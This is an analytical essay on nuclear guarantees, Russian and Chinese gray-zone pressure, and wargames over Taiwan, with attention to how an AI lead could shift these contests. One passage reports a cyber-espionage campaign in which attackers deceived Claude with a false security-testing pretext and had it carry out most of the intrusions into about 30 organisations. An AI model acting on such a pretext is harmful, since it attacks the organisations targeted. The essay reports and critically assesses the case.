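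Two weeks later Russia retreated from the city of Kherson, the capital of a region it had just annexed. Ukraine was still fighting, and the United States was still sending weapons. Stein argues that because Putin never took a warhead out of storage or gave up any control, he only weakly imitated Schelling's "threat that leaves something to chance".

It is unclear what ended the scare. CIDP, a research centre at Queen's University in Canada, credits the allies' firm but calming response. CSIS also mentions Indian and Chinese pressure and events on the battlefield, but does not rank them. Most Russian troops at Kherson escaped across the Dnipro river, so the episode does not show what Putin would have done if Ukraine had trapped them.

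On 6 August 2024 Ukrainian troops entered Russia's Kursk region and captured perhaps 1,000 square kilometres. Russia needed months, and thousands of North Korean soldiers, to drive most of them out. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian air bases with drones hidden in trucks and destroyed bombers of types that can carry nuclear weapons. Both times Russia retaliated only with conventional weapons.

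At talks in Istanbul in March 2022, Ukraine offered a large concession: it would become neutral in return for security guarantees. Russian troops were then on the edge of Kyiv, which is enough to explain the offer without nuclear threats. The talks failed, and nothing since suggests that nuclear threats have changed Ukraine's terms. This fits Sechser's finding that nuclear-armed states rarely succeed in coercing states without nuclear weapons.

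**Russia's nuclear weapons probably helped it to fight Ukraine without also fighting NATO, but it still had to win with conventional weapons.**

### How Ukraine has held out

Russia planned to topple Ukraine's government within 72 hours. Ukrainian troops stopped Russian forces outside Kyiv before most foreign weapons had arrived, though they already had some American and British anti-tank missiles. Foreign help mattered more as the war went on. American intelligence helped Ukraine find targets and gave warning of missile attacks, and Western air defences protected its cities.

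Drones have made it very hard for either army to advance. Ukraine builds millions of them. They can find and hit soldiers and vehicles many kilometres behind the front, so an army that gathers for a large attack quickly takes losses.

By late 2026 Russia's advance had almost stopped. Its forces gained just under 20 square kilometres in November, after losing a little territory in each of the previous two months, according to Arab News' *Russian gains in Ukraine restricted in November*, which uses data from the Institute for the Study of War (ISW), an American research group. At November's pace, Russia would need about 2,000 years to take the rest of Ukraine. Since May its forces had gained an average of about 10.5 square kilometres a month, compared with hundreds a month in 2024 and 2025.

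Russia's losses have meanwhile grown, by Ukraine's count. The Ukrainian General Staff put the number of Russian soldiers killed or badly wounded in November at 68,104, the most in any month of the war, according to Факти ICTV's *Скільки території окупувала Росія у листопаді 2026 року* (2026). Ukraine has a reason to exaggerate this number. President Volodymyr Zelensky also claims that Ukrainian troops have retaken 875 square kilometres around Oleksandrivka since January, according to Infobae's *Rusia tuvo un avance mínimo en Ucrania durante noviembre y perdió terreno* (2026).

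Ukraine is more vulnerable from the air. Bern (2026) reports in *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, December 3, 2026* that Russia is intensifying its strikes on Kyiv and other cities. Ukraine is short of the American Patriot interceptors it needs to stop Russian missiles, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Zelensky talks ‘concrete’ security guarantees with top NATO commander* (2026). Ukraine cannot make these interceptors itself, so the United States also has power over it. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing for about a week to push Ukraine towards negotiations.

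### Whether an AI leader's target could get the same help

Goldstein and Salib argue that proxy wars between nuclear powers usually stay conventional, so the side with the stronger conventional forces can expect to win them. A state that led in AI could then "pick proxy fights with impunity". The war in Ukraine is so far a counterexample, because Russia had a much larger army and has not won. But Ukraine's suppliers had better technology than Russia in many areas. If China led in AI and attacked Indonesia, by contrast, Indonesia's suppliers might have worse technology than China.

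Suppliers might also have too little time. The United States could send Ukraine a weapon and wait for Russia's reaction because Ukraine had survived the first weeks. If China could defeat Indonesia's forces in a week, weapons that took three months to arrive would be useless. Indonesia would need them before the war, when a supplier would find it harder to justify the expense and the quarrel with China.

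Weapons would also be harder to deliver to Indonesia than to Ukraine. Ukraine has land borders with four NATO members, and Russia did not attack the depots there. An American depot in Australia might be equally safe under the nuclear guarantee, but the guarantee would not protect ships carrying weapons from there to Java. The open sea around Indonesia would help only if Chinese drones could not watch every route.

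Drones have served Ukraine well, but they depend on motors, batteries and other parts from China. Indonesia could hardly buy these parts from China if China were attacking it.

Software would be easier to supply than tanks. The United States could send Indonesia its best AI model within hours, as long as Indonesia had computers to run it. Indonesia might defend itself reasonably well with a model only a few months behind China's, but if the model were several years behind, Chinese systems might be able to jam or shoot down most of the drones it controlled.

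### Guarantees for Ukraine after the war

Negotiators are trying to give Ukraine a stronger commitment than the Budapest Memorandum. In December 2025, American officials in Berlin offered an "Article 5-like" guarantee, named after the clause in NATO's treaty that treats an attack on one member as an attack on all. They promised to seek the Senate's approval, according to Global News' *Ukraine peace talks see agreements on security guarantees, EU membership* (2025). RFE/RL's *Zelenskyy* reports that Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, came away believing that the United States would respond militarily to another Russian attack.

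On 6 January 2026 the British and French leaders signed a declaration in Paris committing them to send troops to Ukraine after a peace agreement. The Independent's *What to know about Ukraine allies’ security guarantees* describes plans for military hubs across Ukraine and American-led monitoring of a ceasefire. The Atlantic Council's *Ukraine security guarantees are futile without increased pressure on Putin* objects that the declaration does not specify whether the troops would fight back if Russia attacked.

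By November the American offer looked weaker. The Kyiv Independent's *US rules out troops, military bases in Ukraine under post-war security guarantees* (2026) reports that American negotiators have privately ruled out sending troops to Ukraine or setting up bases there. Zelensky reportedly told allies that he did not understand what the American commitment would mean without troops or bases. NATO's Article 5 lets each member choose its response, so a guarantee that borrowed its wording would not settle whether the United States had to fight.

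The American secretary of state, Marco Rubio, said on 9 November that any guarantee must also be acceptable to Russia. Russian officials have called foreign troops in Ukraine a "legitimate target", although one American official claimed that Putin was privately more open to an Article 5-like arrangement. At talks in Abu Dhabi that ended on 11 November, Russia asked for guarantees of its own and limits on NATO troops in Eastern Europe, according to UA.News' *Negotiations in Abu Dhabi*. If Russia does accept a guarantee for Ukraine, that may be because it does not expect anyone to honour it.

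Ukraine's NATO membership is still under discussion. American negotiators have asked whether Ukraine would leave the Donbas, the eastern region Russia most wants, in exchange for membership. General Alexus Grynkewich, NATO's top commander in Europe, called membership the cheapest way to guarantee European security, according to a record of a meeting on 19 November. Russia's deputy foreign minister rejected the idea the next day.

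Grynkewich visited Kyiv on 30 November. Zelensky said afterwards that the security guarantees were becoming much more concrete, but he had still seen no written commitments, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Security guarantees 'taking on more concrete form,' Zelensky says*. The American envoy Jared Kushner said that the United States and Ukraine were "moving closer to a shared vision", according to Meduza's *Trump envoy Jared Kushner says the U.S. and Ukraine are moving closer* (2026).

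Any guarantee will be hard to believe, because the countries offering it have spent almost five years avoiding war with Russia over Ukraine. According to current-calculus theory, signing a guarantee would not change their reasons for doing so. Ukraine also needs unusually strong reassurance, because it has good reason to expect another attack.

Countries that sent troops to Ukraine would have more at stake, but the planned force is small. tportal's *Zapad kuje plan za mirnodopsku Ukrajinu* puts it at 10,000 to 15,000 soldiers, mainly to monitor a ceasefire. The Ukrainian army would have 800,000, and Kyiv wants its partners to fund that army for at least ten years. Ukraine would then depend less on its partners' willingness to fight and more on their continued funding.

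## Pressure short of war on allies with a nuclear guarantee

Russia has not bombed the depots in Poland and Germany that supply Ukraine, but their supply lines have come under smaller attacks. On 4 August 2026 a drone carrying explosives turned up at Leipzig airport, near an Antonov cargo plane used for military deliveries to Ukraine. Fakti.bg's *Russian sabotage in Europe up 16% in a year* reports that investigators suspected a second drone had collided with a DHL cargo aircraft, and that Russia denies running a sabotage campaign in Europe.

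Germany has an American nuclear guarantee, but it is of little use here because a cargo plane is not worth a nuclear war. Germany would also have to be confident about who sent the drone before it retaliated at all. This is the gray zone, where a state keeps its hostile acts below the level that would trigger a military response. Enough of these acts might still determine who controls an island, or whether a government keeps arming a friendly country.

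### Salami tactics

This method is usually called salami tactics. *Salami Tactics* (2021) traces the term to Mátyás Rákosi, a Hungarian communist leader who claimed in the late 1940s to have beaten his rivals by getting them to slice off pieces of their own party like salami. Schelling applied the idea to the Cold War, writing that an intruder could begin "on a scale too small to provoke a reaction" and then advance so gradually that the defender never faced the dramatic challenge it had promised to meet.

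His best-known illustration, which the blog Athenarium quotes, is a child whose parents tell him not to go in the water. He sits on the bank with his feet in it, then stands up, then wades a little deeper. Soon his parents are telling him not to swim out of sight.

China could try to take the Senkaku Islands from Japan in the same way:

1. Chinese coast guard ships patrol near the islands every day.
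2. They enter Japanese territorial waters and tell fishing boats to leave.
3. They board a Japanese boat for a "safety inspection" and detain the crew overnight.
4. A Chinese crew lands to rescue a stranded sailor, and leaves behind a hut and a radio beacon.
5. Chinese police arrive to guard the beacon.

Few Americans would want to risk nuclear war over any one of these steps, but together they would give China control of an island. Japan's best chance to stop this would be to remove the hut before the police arrived, because China would then have to choose between giving up and openly using force.

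### Korea and the seas around China

On 26 March 2010 an explosion sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* near the disputed sea border with North Korea, killing 46 sailors. Investigators from South Korea and four other countries concluded that a North Korean torpedo caused the explosion. North Korea denied responsibility, and in July the UN Security Council condemned the attack without naming an attacker.

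That November North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing two marines and two civilians. This time it was clear who had attacked. South Korea fired back with artillery and considered a larger response. Robert Gates, then the American defence secretary, wrote in his memoirs that he and other American leaders spent days talking South Korea out of a plan that involved aircraft.

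Deniability was therefore not the main obstacle to a stronger response, at least at Yeonpyeong. American weakness was not the main obstacle either. In 2010 North Korea had at most a few nuclear weapons and no proven way to deliver one to the United States, yet the American guarantee did not prevent either attack. A guarantee can thus fail to prevent attacks short of war even if the patron has not fallen behind in AI.

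China has used less violence but kept up the pressure for longer. In 1999 the Philippines ran an old warship aground on Second Thomas Shoal, a reef that China also claims, and has kept a few marines aboard. Chinese coast guard ships have repeatedly blocked the marines' supply boats or fired water cannon at the boats. On 17 June 2024 Chinese personnel with knives and axes confronted Filipino sailors on a supply mission, and one sailor lost a thumb. The Philippines has no nuclear guarantee, but the United States says the two countries' defence treaty covers armed attacks on Philippine government vessels. Neither ally treated the clash as an armed attack. The following month, China and the Philippines agreed on arrangements for supply trips.

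The Philippines had already lost control of another reef, Scarborough Shoal, after a standoff in 2012. The Philippine ships left, the Chinese ships stayed, and China has controlled access since.

Japan has done better at the Senkakus, which the United States explicitly says its treaty covers. Japan's coast guard counted Chinese government ships in the waters just outside the islands' territorial sea on 355 days in 2024. Japan still controls the islands, but it has to keep its own ships there to demonstrate that control.

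### Sabotage in Europe

In Europe, much of the pressure targets military aid to Ukraine. CSIS's *Russia’s Shadow War Against the West* counts attacks and plots with physical effects, such as fires and cut cables, and requires at least three credible sources for Russian involvement. It leaves out disinformation and most hacking. The International Center for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a Dutch think tank, counts operations it can confidently attribute to Russia, including ones that never got past planning. The Moscow Times' *Russia Linked to 151 Hybrid Warfare Operations in Europe Since 2022* (2026) gives both the ICCT's total and the number of suspected cases in Germany.

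| Who counted | What they counted | Number |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Physical attacks and plots in Europe | 3 in 2022, 12 in 2023, 34 in 2024 |
| ICCT | Operations in Europe confidently attributed to Russia | 151 since February 2022 |
| German security agencies | Suspected sabotage attempts in Germany | 320 in 2025 |

The number of incidents counted depends heavily on the standard of proof. The ICCT attributes 15 incidents in Germany to Russia over four years, less than a twentieth of the number German agencies suspected in a single year.

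Another dataset, by Charlie Edwards and Nate Seidenstein of the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), shows that Russian sabotage in Europe almost quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, according to bne IntelliNews' *Russian sabotage operations in Europe almost quadrupled in 2024, IISS says* (2026). Sabotage then fell for a while. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Sabotage as a New Normal* reports that Seth Jones of CSIS found only four cases in the first half of 2025.

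The fall did not last. The Insider's *Russian acts of sabotage in Europe up 16% over the past year* reports that arson attacks rose from 7 to 14 in the year to September, and incidents involving explosives from 4 to 11, citing an IISS update from November 2026. The article's percentages for each type of incident imply that the total number recorded, including spying, fell from about 100 to about 90. Russian operations seem to have become more violent but not more numerous.

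Most of the people who carry out these operations are unskilled recruits, many of them criminals whom Russian intelligence finds online. Some do not know what is in the packages they carry. In 2024, parcels containing a magnesium-based incendiary caught fire at DHL sites in Germany, Britain and Poland. Polish prosecutors believe they were a trial run for sending parcels to the United States and Canada. German police found that the fire systems on most planes would have had difficulty putting out such a fire.

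The roughly 20 drones that entered Poland on the night of 9 September 2025 were a more open challenge. Polish and Dutch fighters shot some down, and Poland requested consultations under Article 4 of NATO's treaty, which any member can do if it feels threatened. Everyone knew the drones were Russian, but not whether Russia had sent them into Poland on purpose. Russia said it had not planned to hit anything there, and President Trump suggested that the incursion could have been a mistake.

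### Doubtful cases

Damage to cables in the Baltic Sea is especially hard to attribute, because a dragging anchor can be an accident. CSIS lists the *Vezhen*, which damaged a cable between Latvia and Sweden in January 2025, among its examples of Russian attacks, but Swedish prosecutors blamed bad weather, faulty equipment and poor seamanship. CSIS also lists the *Eagle S*, a tanker that damaged a power cable between Finland and Estonia on Christmas Day 2024. A Finnish court dismissed the case against three of its officers in October 2025 because it lacked jurisdiction. Another example is an explosion at a BAE Systems weapons plant in Wales, though CSIS notes that the company found no evidence of sabotage.

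A government can be sure that a campaign exists without being sure about any single incident. Suppose investigators give each of 20 fires an independent 50 per cent chance of being Russian sabotage. They should expect Russia to have started about ten, and the chance that it started none is less than one in a million. The estimates may not be independent, though, since investigators who expect to find Russian sabotage could make the same mistake 20 times. And to convict a crew of damaging a cable, a court needs proof about that particular incident.

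### Has deterrence failed?

Many analysts think that success in the gray zone has emboldened Russia. Wired-Gov's *Deterring Kremlin Grey Zone Aggression Against NATO* argues that such success gives Russian leaders a sense of impunity and makes an attack on the Baltic states more likely. CSIS suspects that Russia stepped up its sabotage partly because it faced so few consequences for the first attacks.

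*The Shadow of Deterrence* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2024) argues that small attacks can be a sign that deterrence is working. A state that would like to invade may settle for sabotage because it fears the war that an invasion would start.

Suppose sabotage against Estonia is worth 2 to Russia. If an invasion would be worth 10 without NATO's guarantee and −40 with it, Russia chooses sabotage because of the guarantee. But if an invasion would be worth only 1 even without the guarantee, Russia would choose sabotage anyway. An observer who sees only the sabotage therefore can't tell whether the guarantee prevented an invasion.

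To tell these possibilities apart, Gannon and colleagues examined whether Russia acts differently where NATO is less likely to fight. Their article for E-IR, a website on international relations, compares three cases. When Estonia, a NATO member, removed a Soviet-era statue in 2007, Russia responded with cyberattacks that Estonian police could handle. In 2008 it openly invaded Georgia, which had only a vague promise of NATO membership. The researchers place Russia's actions in Ukraine from 2014 between the two, because NATO cared more about Ukraine than about Georgia. They also analysed 82 Russian interventions from 1994 to 2018 and found that those against NATO members were less intense. Where the threat of war was stronger, Russia used hacking and election interference instead of special forces.

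The Ukrainian case fits less neatly than they suggest. Russia disguised its troops there at first, but it also annexed Crimea, and the fighting in eastern Ukraine had killed about 14,000 people by the end of 2021, many times more than died in the five-day war in Georgia. Georgia differed from Estonia in more than its relationship with NATO, since Russian troops were already stationed in two breakaway Georgian regions. The statistical result is stronger evidence than the three cases, but its data end before the current sabotage campaign.

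Their model also implies that defending well against small attacks can backfire. Suppose sabotage and proxy fighting in Ukraine were worth 2 to Russia, and an invasion 1. If better Ukrainian defences cut the value of the small attacks to 0.5, invasion would become the better choice. Five weeks before Russia invaded, *Why Did Russia Escalate Its Gray Zone Conflict in Ukraine?* (Gannon, Gartzke and colleagues, 2022) gave roughly this explanation for the Russian troops massing on the border.

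Estonia has less reason to worry about this. If invading it is worth −40 to Russia, stopping more sabotage will not make invasion attractive. **An ally with a strong guarantee can therefore defend itself against small attacks more safely than a country without one.** That would change if its patron fell so far behind in AI that Russia, or a state leading in AI, no longer feared the larger war.

The guarantee can prevent an invasion and still do nothing about sabotage, so the pessimists and Gannon and colleagues may both be right. The ally needs to know whether the small attacks add up to a real loss. In Europe they have not so far. The IISS found that they had not led to a significant cut in military aid to Ukraine, and The Kyiv Independent's *Russian sabotage attacks across Europe fall short of strategic goals* notes that European defence spending rose by 12.6 per cent in 2025. China, by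 contrast, gained control of Scarborough Shoal. Russia needs European governments to change their policy, which they can refuse to do, but China only had to keep its ships in place after the Philippine ships left.

### More operations and murkier evidence

In November 2025 Anthropic reported what it called the first largely automated cyber-espionage campaign. It said a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. The attackers told Claude that it was doing security testing for a legitimate firm. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, and that people stepped in at only four to six important decisions in each operation.

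Outside researchers had reasons to be sceptical. Anthropic did not publish the technical details that would have let others look for the same intruders or check who they were. The attackers relied mainly on ordinary hacking tools, and Claude's output sometimes listed supposedly stolen passwords that did not work. Anthropic also benefits if people take such threats seriously, because it sells AI for cyber defence. China denied involvement. The campaign is decent evidence that AI lets a small team attack many targets at once. But the attackers were spying and made no demands, so it provides no evidence that such attacks can make a government give in.

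AI could expand physical sabotage too. Russian officers now have to find and instruct their recruits, and a chatbot could do much of that with hundreds of people at a time. But it would not make the recruits more competent, and each extra operation would add to the risk of a disaster. If each has a 0.1 per cent chance of killing hundreds of people, 30 operations carry a 3 per cent risk of at least one such disaster, and 1,000 carry a 63 per cent risk. An attacker that wants to stay in the gray zone therefore has to limit its physical attacks. Hacking is less likely to kill anyone, so a state that led in AI could expand it further.

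AI could make attacks easier or harder to attribute. Anthropic could study the campaign because the attackers' instructions passed through its servers. An intelligence agency that downloaded a model and ran it privately would leave no such record. AI could also imitate another country's hackers, or write new malicious code for every target, which would deprive investigators of the reused code that often links one attack to another. A government caught running an AI agent could claim, perhaps sometimes truthfully, that the agent had acted without orders.

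Defenders can use AI to compare ship movements, phone records and payments far faster than human analysts could. But they also have to convince their allies, because NATO decides by consensus. An attacker that led in AI might forge evidence that the patron's systems could not expose, and a few doubtful governments would be enough to delay a response. Amodei's worry that a takeover might offer no clear moment to respond would then apply to sabotage too.

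### Responses without nuclear threats

European governments have arrested recruits, closed Russian consulates and expelled more than 750 Russian diplomats. NATO set up a unit in 2023 to coordinate protection of undersea cables and pipelines, and later sent ships, aircraft and drones to patrol the Baltic in an operation called Baltic Sentry. After arson attacks on ground stations for the Starlink satellite network in autumn 2026, Poland, Germany, Lithuania and Bulgaria planned a joint investigation.

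The IISS found that such measures had disrupted individual operations but had not deterred Russia. They may have contributed to the drop in sabotage in early 2025, but sabotage rose again while they were still in force. Arresting a recruit does little harm to Russian intelligence when it can hire another online.

Proposals for a stronger response differ over whether to punish Russia or make sabotage harder. CSIS wants NATO countries to launch cyberattacks on Russian military and commercial targets, toughen sanctions, and act against the tankers Russia uses to evade them. Maass (2025) prefers to define "gray zone aggression" in law, criminalize its methods, and create shared bodies to establish who is responsible. Shared findings would help convince doubtful allies but would take time to produce.

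The IISS suggests that NATO members announce in advance how much harm would trigger which response. The Hindustan Times' *Russia Escalates Attacks on Europe* objects that Russia might treat any harm below these thresholds as permitted, and that NATO would lose credibility if Russia crossed one and NATO failed to act. The Hindustan Times instead proposes confiscating frozen Russian assets as punishment for past attacks.

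In March 2013 South Korea and the United States signed a joint plan for conventional retaliation against small North Korean attacks, with South Korea in the lead and American forces in support. The plan gave South Korea more assurance of help after another attack like the shelling of Yeonpyeong, and gave the United States a say in how far the retaliation would go.

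## Taiwan, a partner without a formal guarantee

South Korea has a defence treaty with the United States and a joint plan for retaliating against small attacks. Taiwan, a democracy of 23 million people about 160 kilometres from the Chinese mainland, has had no such treaty since 1980. China claims the island and refuses to rule out taking it by force. If China led in AI, Taiwan would probably be the first place where it tested how much risk the United States would take for a partner.

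### How Taiwan lost its treaty

In December 1954 the United States signed a mutual defence treaty with the Nationalist government on Taiwan, which it recognised at the time as the government of all China. In December 1978 President Carter announced that he would recognise the communist government in Beijing instead, and gave a year's notice to end the treaty, which lapsed on 1 January 1980.

Congress filled part of the gap with the Taiwan Relations Act of April 1979. The Act makes it American policy to provide Taiwan with weapons for its defence and to keep American forces able to resist coercion of the island. Under the Act, any attempt to decide Taiwan's future by force, boycott or embargo is of "grave concern" to the United States. If a threat arises, the president must tell Congress, and they decide together what to do, though they could lawfully decide to do nothing.

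Taiwan began secret work on nuclear weapons for its own protection after China's first nuclear test in 1964. American pressure in the 1970s slowed the work but did not end it. In January 1988 Chang Hsien-yi, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist and CIA informant, left for the United States with details of the programme. The Reagan administration then made Taiwan shut down the research reactor that could have produced plutonium for weapons. The United States had withdrawn its promise to defend Taiwan eight years earlier, and now it also stopped Taiwan from developing nuclear weapons as a substitute.

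American presidents have mostly kept to strategic ambiguity since then. Joe Biden said four times that American forces would defend Taiwan, and each time his officials said US policy had not changed. Donald Trump has said that only he knows what he would do, according to RMF24's *USA otrzymały wyraźne ostrzeżenie od Chin. Trump odpowiedział ws. Tajwanu* (2026).

### Exercises, arms sales and the summits of 2026

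China held seven major military exercises in the region between 2022 and early December 2025, according to The Republic of Agora (2025). It held another at the end of December, less than two weeks after the United States announced about $11 billion in arms sales to Taiwan.

A further arms package, worth $14 billion, still awaits Trump's approval. He and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. *White House jokes that Trump could sell weapons to China and Taiwan* (Finley 2026) reports that Beijing wants the sales to stop. In September Trump told Xi that the sales were routine and asked whether China would like to buy American weapons too. Taiwan's defence minister insisted afterwards that American policy on arms sales had not changed, according to Newsday's *Taiwan says US arms sales to island are unchanged* (2026).

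Analysts quoted in Focus Taiwan's *U.S. may delay Taiwan arms sale amid more Trump-Xi meetings* (2026) thought Washington might hold the package back because Trump and Xi would meet twice more that year. The last of those meetings is due in Miami on 14 and 15 December (*Trump-Xi-Gipfel in Miami*, 2026). In Fakti.bg's *Expert*, Zack Cooper of the American Enterprise Institute expects no decision on the weapons before then. In 1982 President Reagan assured Taiwan that the United States had not agreed to consult Beijing about arms sales. Timing the sales around summits gives Xi some of the influence that Reagan meant to deny Beijing, even if it is not the same as consulting.

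The official wording has changed less. In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence, according to the Chinese state news agency quoted in IBTimes UK's *Trump Says US Does Not Support Taiwan Independence*. This is the usual American wording. Beijing wants the United States to say instead that it opposes independence, which would put more of the blame for any crisis on Taiwan.

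### Ambiguity or an explicit promise

*Wargaming A Chinese Invasion* (Cancian 2023) gives "dual deterrence" as another name for strategic ambiguity, because the policy aims to deter both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence. Chinese leaders have to plan for an American fleet to arrive, while Taiwanese leaders cannot count on one if they provoke the war. In December 2003 Taiwan's president, Chen Shui-bian, was planning a referendum that Beijing saw as a step towards independence. President George W. Bush, with the Chinese premier beside him, publicly rebuked Chen. Bush might have had less influence over Taiwan if it had been sure of American protection.

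Supporters of an explicit promise answer that it could cover only unprovoked attacks. The Senate used a similar condition to restrain Syngman Rhee in South Korea. But a president would still have to decide during a crisis whether Taiwan had provoked China, which would bring back some of the ambiguity. Taiwan's leaders also have good reason to be careful whatever the United States promises, because even a war that China lost would probably wreck the island.

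Richard Haass and David Sacks made the best-known case for an explicit promise in *Foreign Affairs* in 2020. They argued that China's military had grown so much that ambiguity was unlikely to deter Beijing, and that a clear statement would reduce the risk of China miscalculating. Bonnie Glaser, Jessica Chen Weiss and Thomas Christensen replied to such arguments in 2023, pointing out that a threat deters only if the other side also believes it will not lose what it cares about most by holding back.

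The formula for deterrence shows how a promise to defend Taiwan could backfire. Suppose taking Taiwan unopposed is worth 30 to China, and a war with the United States would be a loss of 100. If China loses nothing by waiting, any chance of American intervention above 23 per cent will deter it, so an ambiguous policy is enough if it leads Chinese leaders to put the chance at 40 per cent. Now suppose an explicit promise raises their estimate to 60 per cent, but also persuades them that waiting means losing Taiwan permanently, which they count as a loss of 50. The threshold rises to (30 + 50)/(30 + 100), or 62 per cent, which is above their estimate, so China attacks.

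If China led in AI, the choice between the two policies would matter less, because Chinese leaders might fully believe that American forces would defend Taiwan and still expect to defeat them.

### An invasion

Mark Cancian of CSIS, Matthew Cancian of the US Naval War College and Eric Heginbotham of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have used wargames to examine whether American forces could save Taiwan. Their first game, which they ran 24 times, was set during an invasion in 2026. They used fixed rules to decide the results of combat, based on data about modern weapons and on past operations such as Normandy and the Falklands. They ran the scenario they thought most likely three times and then varied the assumptions.

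In every run, China first destroyed most of Taiwan's navy and air force within hours. In most runs the invasion then failed because American submarines and aircraft crippled the fleet carrying and supplying the Chinese troops. Taiwan stayed autonomous but lost electricity and basic services. The United States typically lost two aircraft carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. In three weeks it suffered about half as many casualties as in 20 years of war in Iraq and Afghanistan.

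Cancian and his co-authors concluded that the defence could succeed only if Taiwan's army held the line and American forces joined the fighting quickly, could use their bases in Japan, and had plenty of long-range anti-ship missiles. The United States could not supply Taiwan during the war as it has supplied Ukraine, because China could cut the island off for weeks or months. Taiwan would have to start with all the weapons it needed, so the delay to the $14 billion package could weaken its defence as well as its confidence. Japan could face Chinese missiles over an island it has no duty to defend, which is the kind of entrapment that allies fear.

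Other war games have gone worse for Taiwan. The National Interest's *U.S.-China War over Taiwan* reports that the armed forces' own games tend to end in bitter American defeat. CIMSEC's *Red Dragon Rising* (2024), a review of games held from 2016 to 2023, found that results varied widely and that American and Taiwanese chances declined over the period. The armed forces' results are not necessarily more realistic, because they may choose harsh assumptions to find their own weaknesses.

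### Nuclear weapons in the wargames

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian 2024) moved the invasion to 2028 and let the players use nuclear weapons. The researchers ran this version 15 times with 85 participants, and members of the American intelligence community played China. The invasion force faced defeat in 12 games, and seven Chinese teams then used nuclear weapons, typically 12 to 30 of them. Many feared that losing the war could end Communist Party rule.

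| American response to Chinese nuclear use | Games | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrew from the war | 2 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked China's nuclear forces | 1 | China kept part of Taiwan |
| Attacked cities, or targets inside them | 3 | All-out nuclear war |
| Attacked Chinese troops on Taiwan | 1 | China lost its foothold |

One American team also used nuclear weapons first, because it wrongly thought it was losing.

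In these war games, the danger came mainly from deliberate choices by the losing side, whereas Schelling expected much of the danger in a war between nuclear powers to come from loss of control. Conventional attacks on the Chinese mainland did not lead to nuclear use in them, but in one of two other exercises, reported by CNAS (2023), the Chinese team answered such attacks with a small nuclear strike on Guam. Both Chinese teams in the CNAS exercises also made nuclear threats at the start to keep the United States out, much as Putin did in 2022.

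The American guarantee to Japan worked fairly well. Chinese teams attacked Japan with nuclear weapons in only one game, and most of them thought doing so would be as serious as attacking the United States. But China was not trying to conquer Japan in these games, so they are a weak test of what would happen if it were.

### A blockade

China could also try to cut off Taiwan's fuel. *Lights Out?* (Cancian 2025) describes 26 war games about a blockade in 2028. In 21 of them, the researchers fixed how far each side would escalate, from coast guard crews boarding merchant ships to missile strikes on the Chinese mainland. In the other five, the players chose how far to escalate. Each turn represented a week, and a game could cover 20 weeks.

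Without new deliveries, Taiwan's natural gas ran out in about 10 days, its coal in seven weeks and its oil in 20 weeks. Taiwan's forces could defeat a blockade that used only China's coast guard. When China used submarines and mines and the United States did not fight, China sank 40 per cent of the ships heading for the island.

American convoys kept Taiwan supplied in most scenarios, often with heavy losses. In one such game, described in CSIS's *Report Launch* (2025), electricity production fell to 35 per cent of normal before recovering, and the convoys lost more than a hundred merchant ships. Two of the five games without fixed limits ended with missiles hitting mainland China, Guam and Japan.

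At the same event Scott Swift, a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet, pointed to a milder option called a quarantine, in which China could inspect ships and claim to be enforcing its own laws. A blockade, by contrast, is an act of war. A quarantine would give China the same advantage as salami tactics elsewhere, since nobody would want to fire the first shot over an inspection. Jennifer Kavanagh of Defense Priorities thought a coalition against a blockade would be hard to build, because few countries would feel threatened by having to reroute their ships.

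### A simulation in favour of more nuclear weapons

Keay and Peters (2026), in *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability*, argue for putting more American nuclear weapons in the region. They wrote the paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. They had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play both sides of a war over Taiwan in 2030, running each of four scenarios 100 times. In the baseline, the United States was short of precision weapons and Chinese troops had already landed. Another scenario added American nuclear-armed aircraft and missiles based near China.

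| Share of runs in which | Baseline | More American nuclear weapons nearby |
|---|---|---|
| The United States won | 21% | 35% |
| China won | 32% | 19% |
| The two sides negotiated a settlement | 24% | 31% |
| China used nuclear weapons first | About 15% | About 10% |

Keay and Peters want the United States to station such weapons in places like Guam, Japan, Australia and South Korea, and to plan to use them first against an invasion force. When the simulated United States struck first, it won in about a quarter of runs. They report an all-out nuclear exchange in 13.7 per cent of those runs, which cannot be right because a percentage of 100 runs must be a whole number.

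The small drop in Chinese nuclear use could easily be chance. More runs would show whether it was, but not whether Chinese leaders would behave like GPT-5.1. The researchers also gave the model their own theory of escalation and data from an exercise with 15 people, so its results don't independently support the theory. The Heritage Foundation's *Limited Nuclear War Over Taiwan* explains that the exercise was designed to introduce nuclear escalation three weeks into the war.

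*What Wargames Reveal About Expanding the U.S. Nuclear Arsenal* draws the opposite conclusion from the CSIS games (Cancian 2025). The Chinese teams that used nuclear weapons knew that the United States had more, and did not care whether it could retaliate with 300 warheads or 1,000. No American team felt that it lacked a suitable weapon for a limited reply. This is better evidence than a language model's choices, because the players were specialists and could explain their reasons. But the researchers did not vary the size of the American arsenal, so they could not directly observe whether a larger one would have changed anything.

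Wargames are good at revealing what an outcome depends on, such as Japanese bases or stocks of natural gas. They cannot give the probability of an invasion or of nuclear use, because the players risk nothing and nobody knows how closely they resemble real leaders. **They can suggest whether American forces could save Taiwan, but not whether a president would send them.**

### How an AI lead could change the war

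In CSIS's first game, the invasion usually failed because China lost its ships. If the United States led in AI, drone swarms could help sink them. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said in 2024 that he wanted to turn the strait into an "unmanned hellscape" and delay an invasion for a month while other forces prepared. If Taiwan owned enough of these drones before the war, it could start sinking ships without waiting for an American president to risk an aircraft carrier.

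A Chinese lead in AI would do the most damage if it helped China track American submarines or shoot down anti-ship missiles, because these did much to counter the invasion in the war game. Better targeting of air bases would add less, because about 90 per cent of aircraft losses already happened on the ground and runways are easy to find without advanced AI. China would still have to move an army and its supplies across open water, and a lead of a few months would probably not make that safe.

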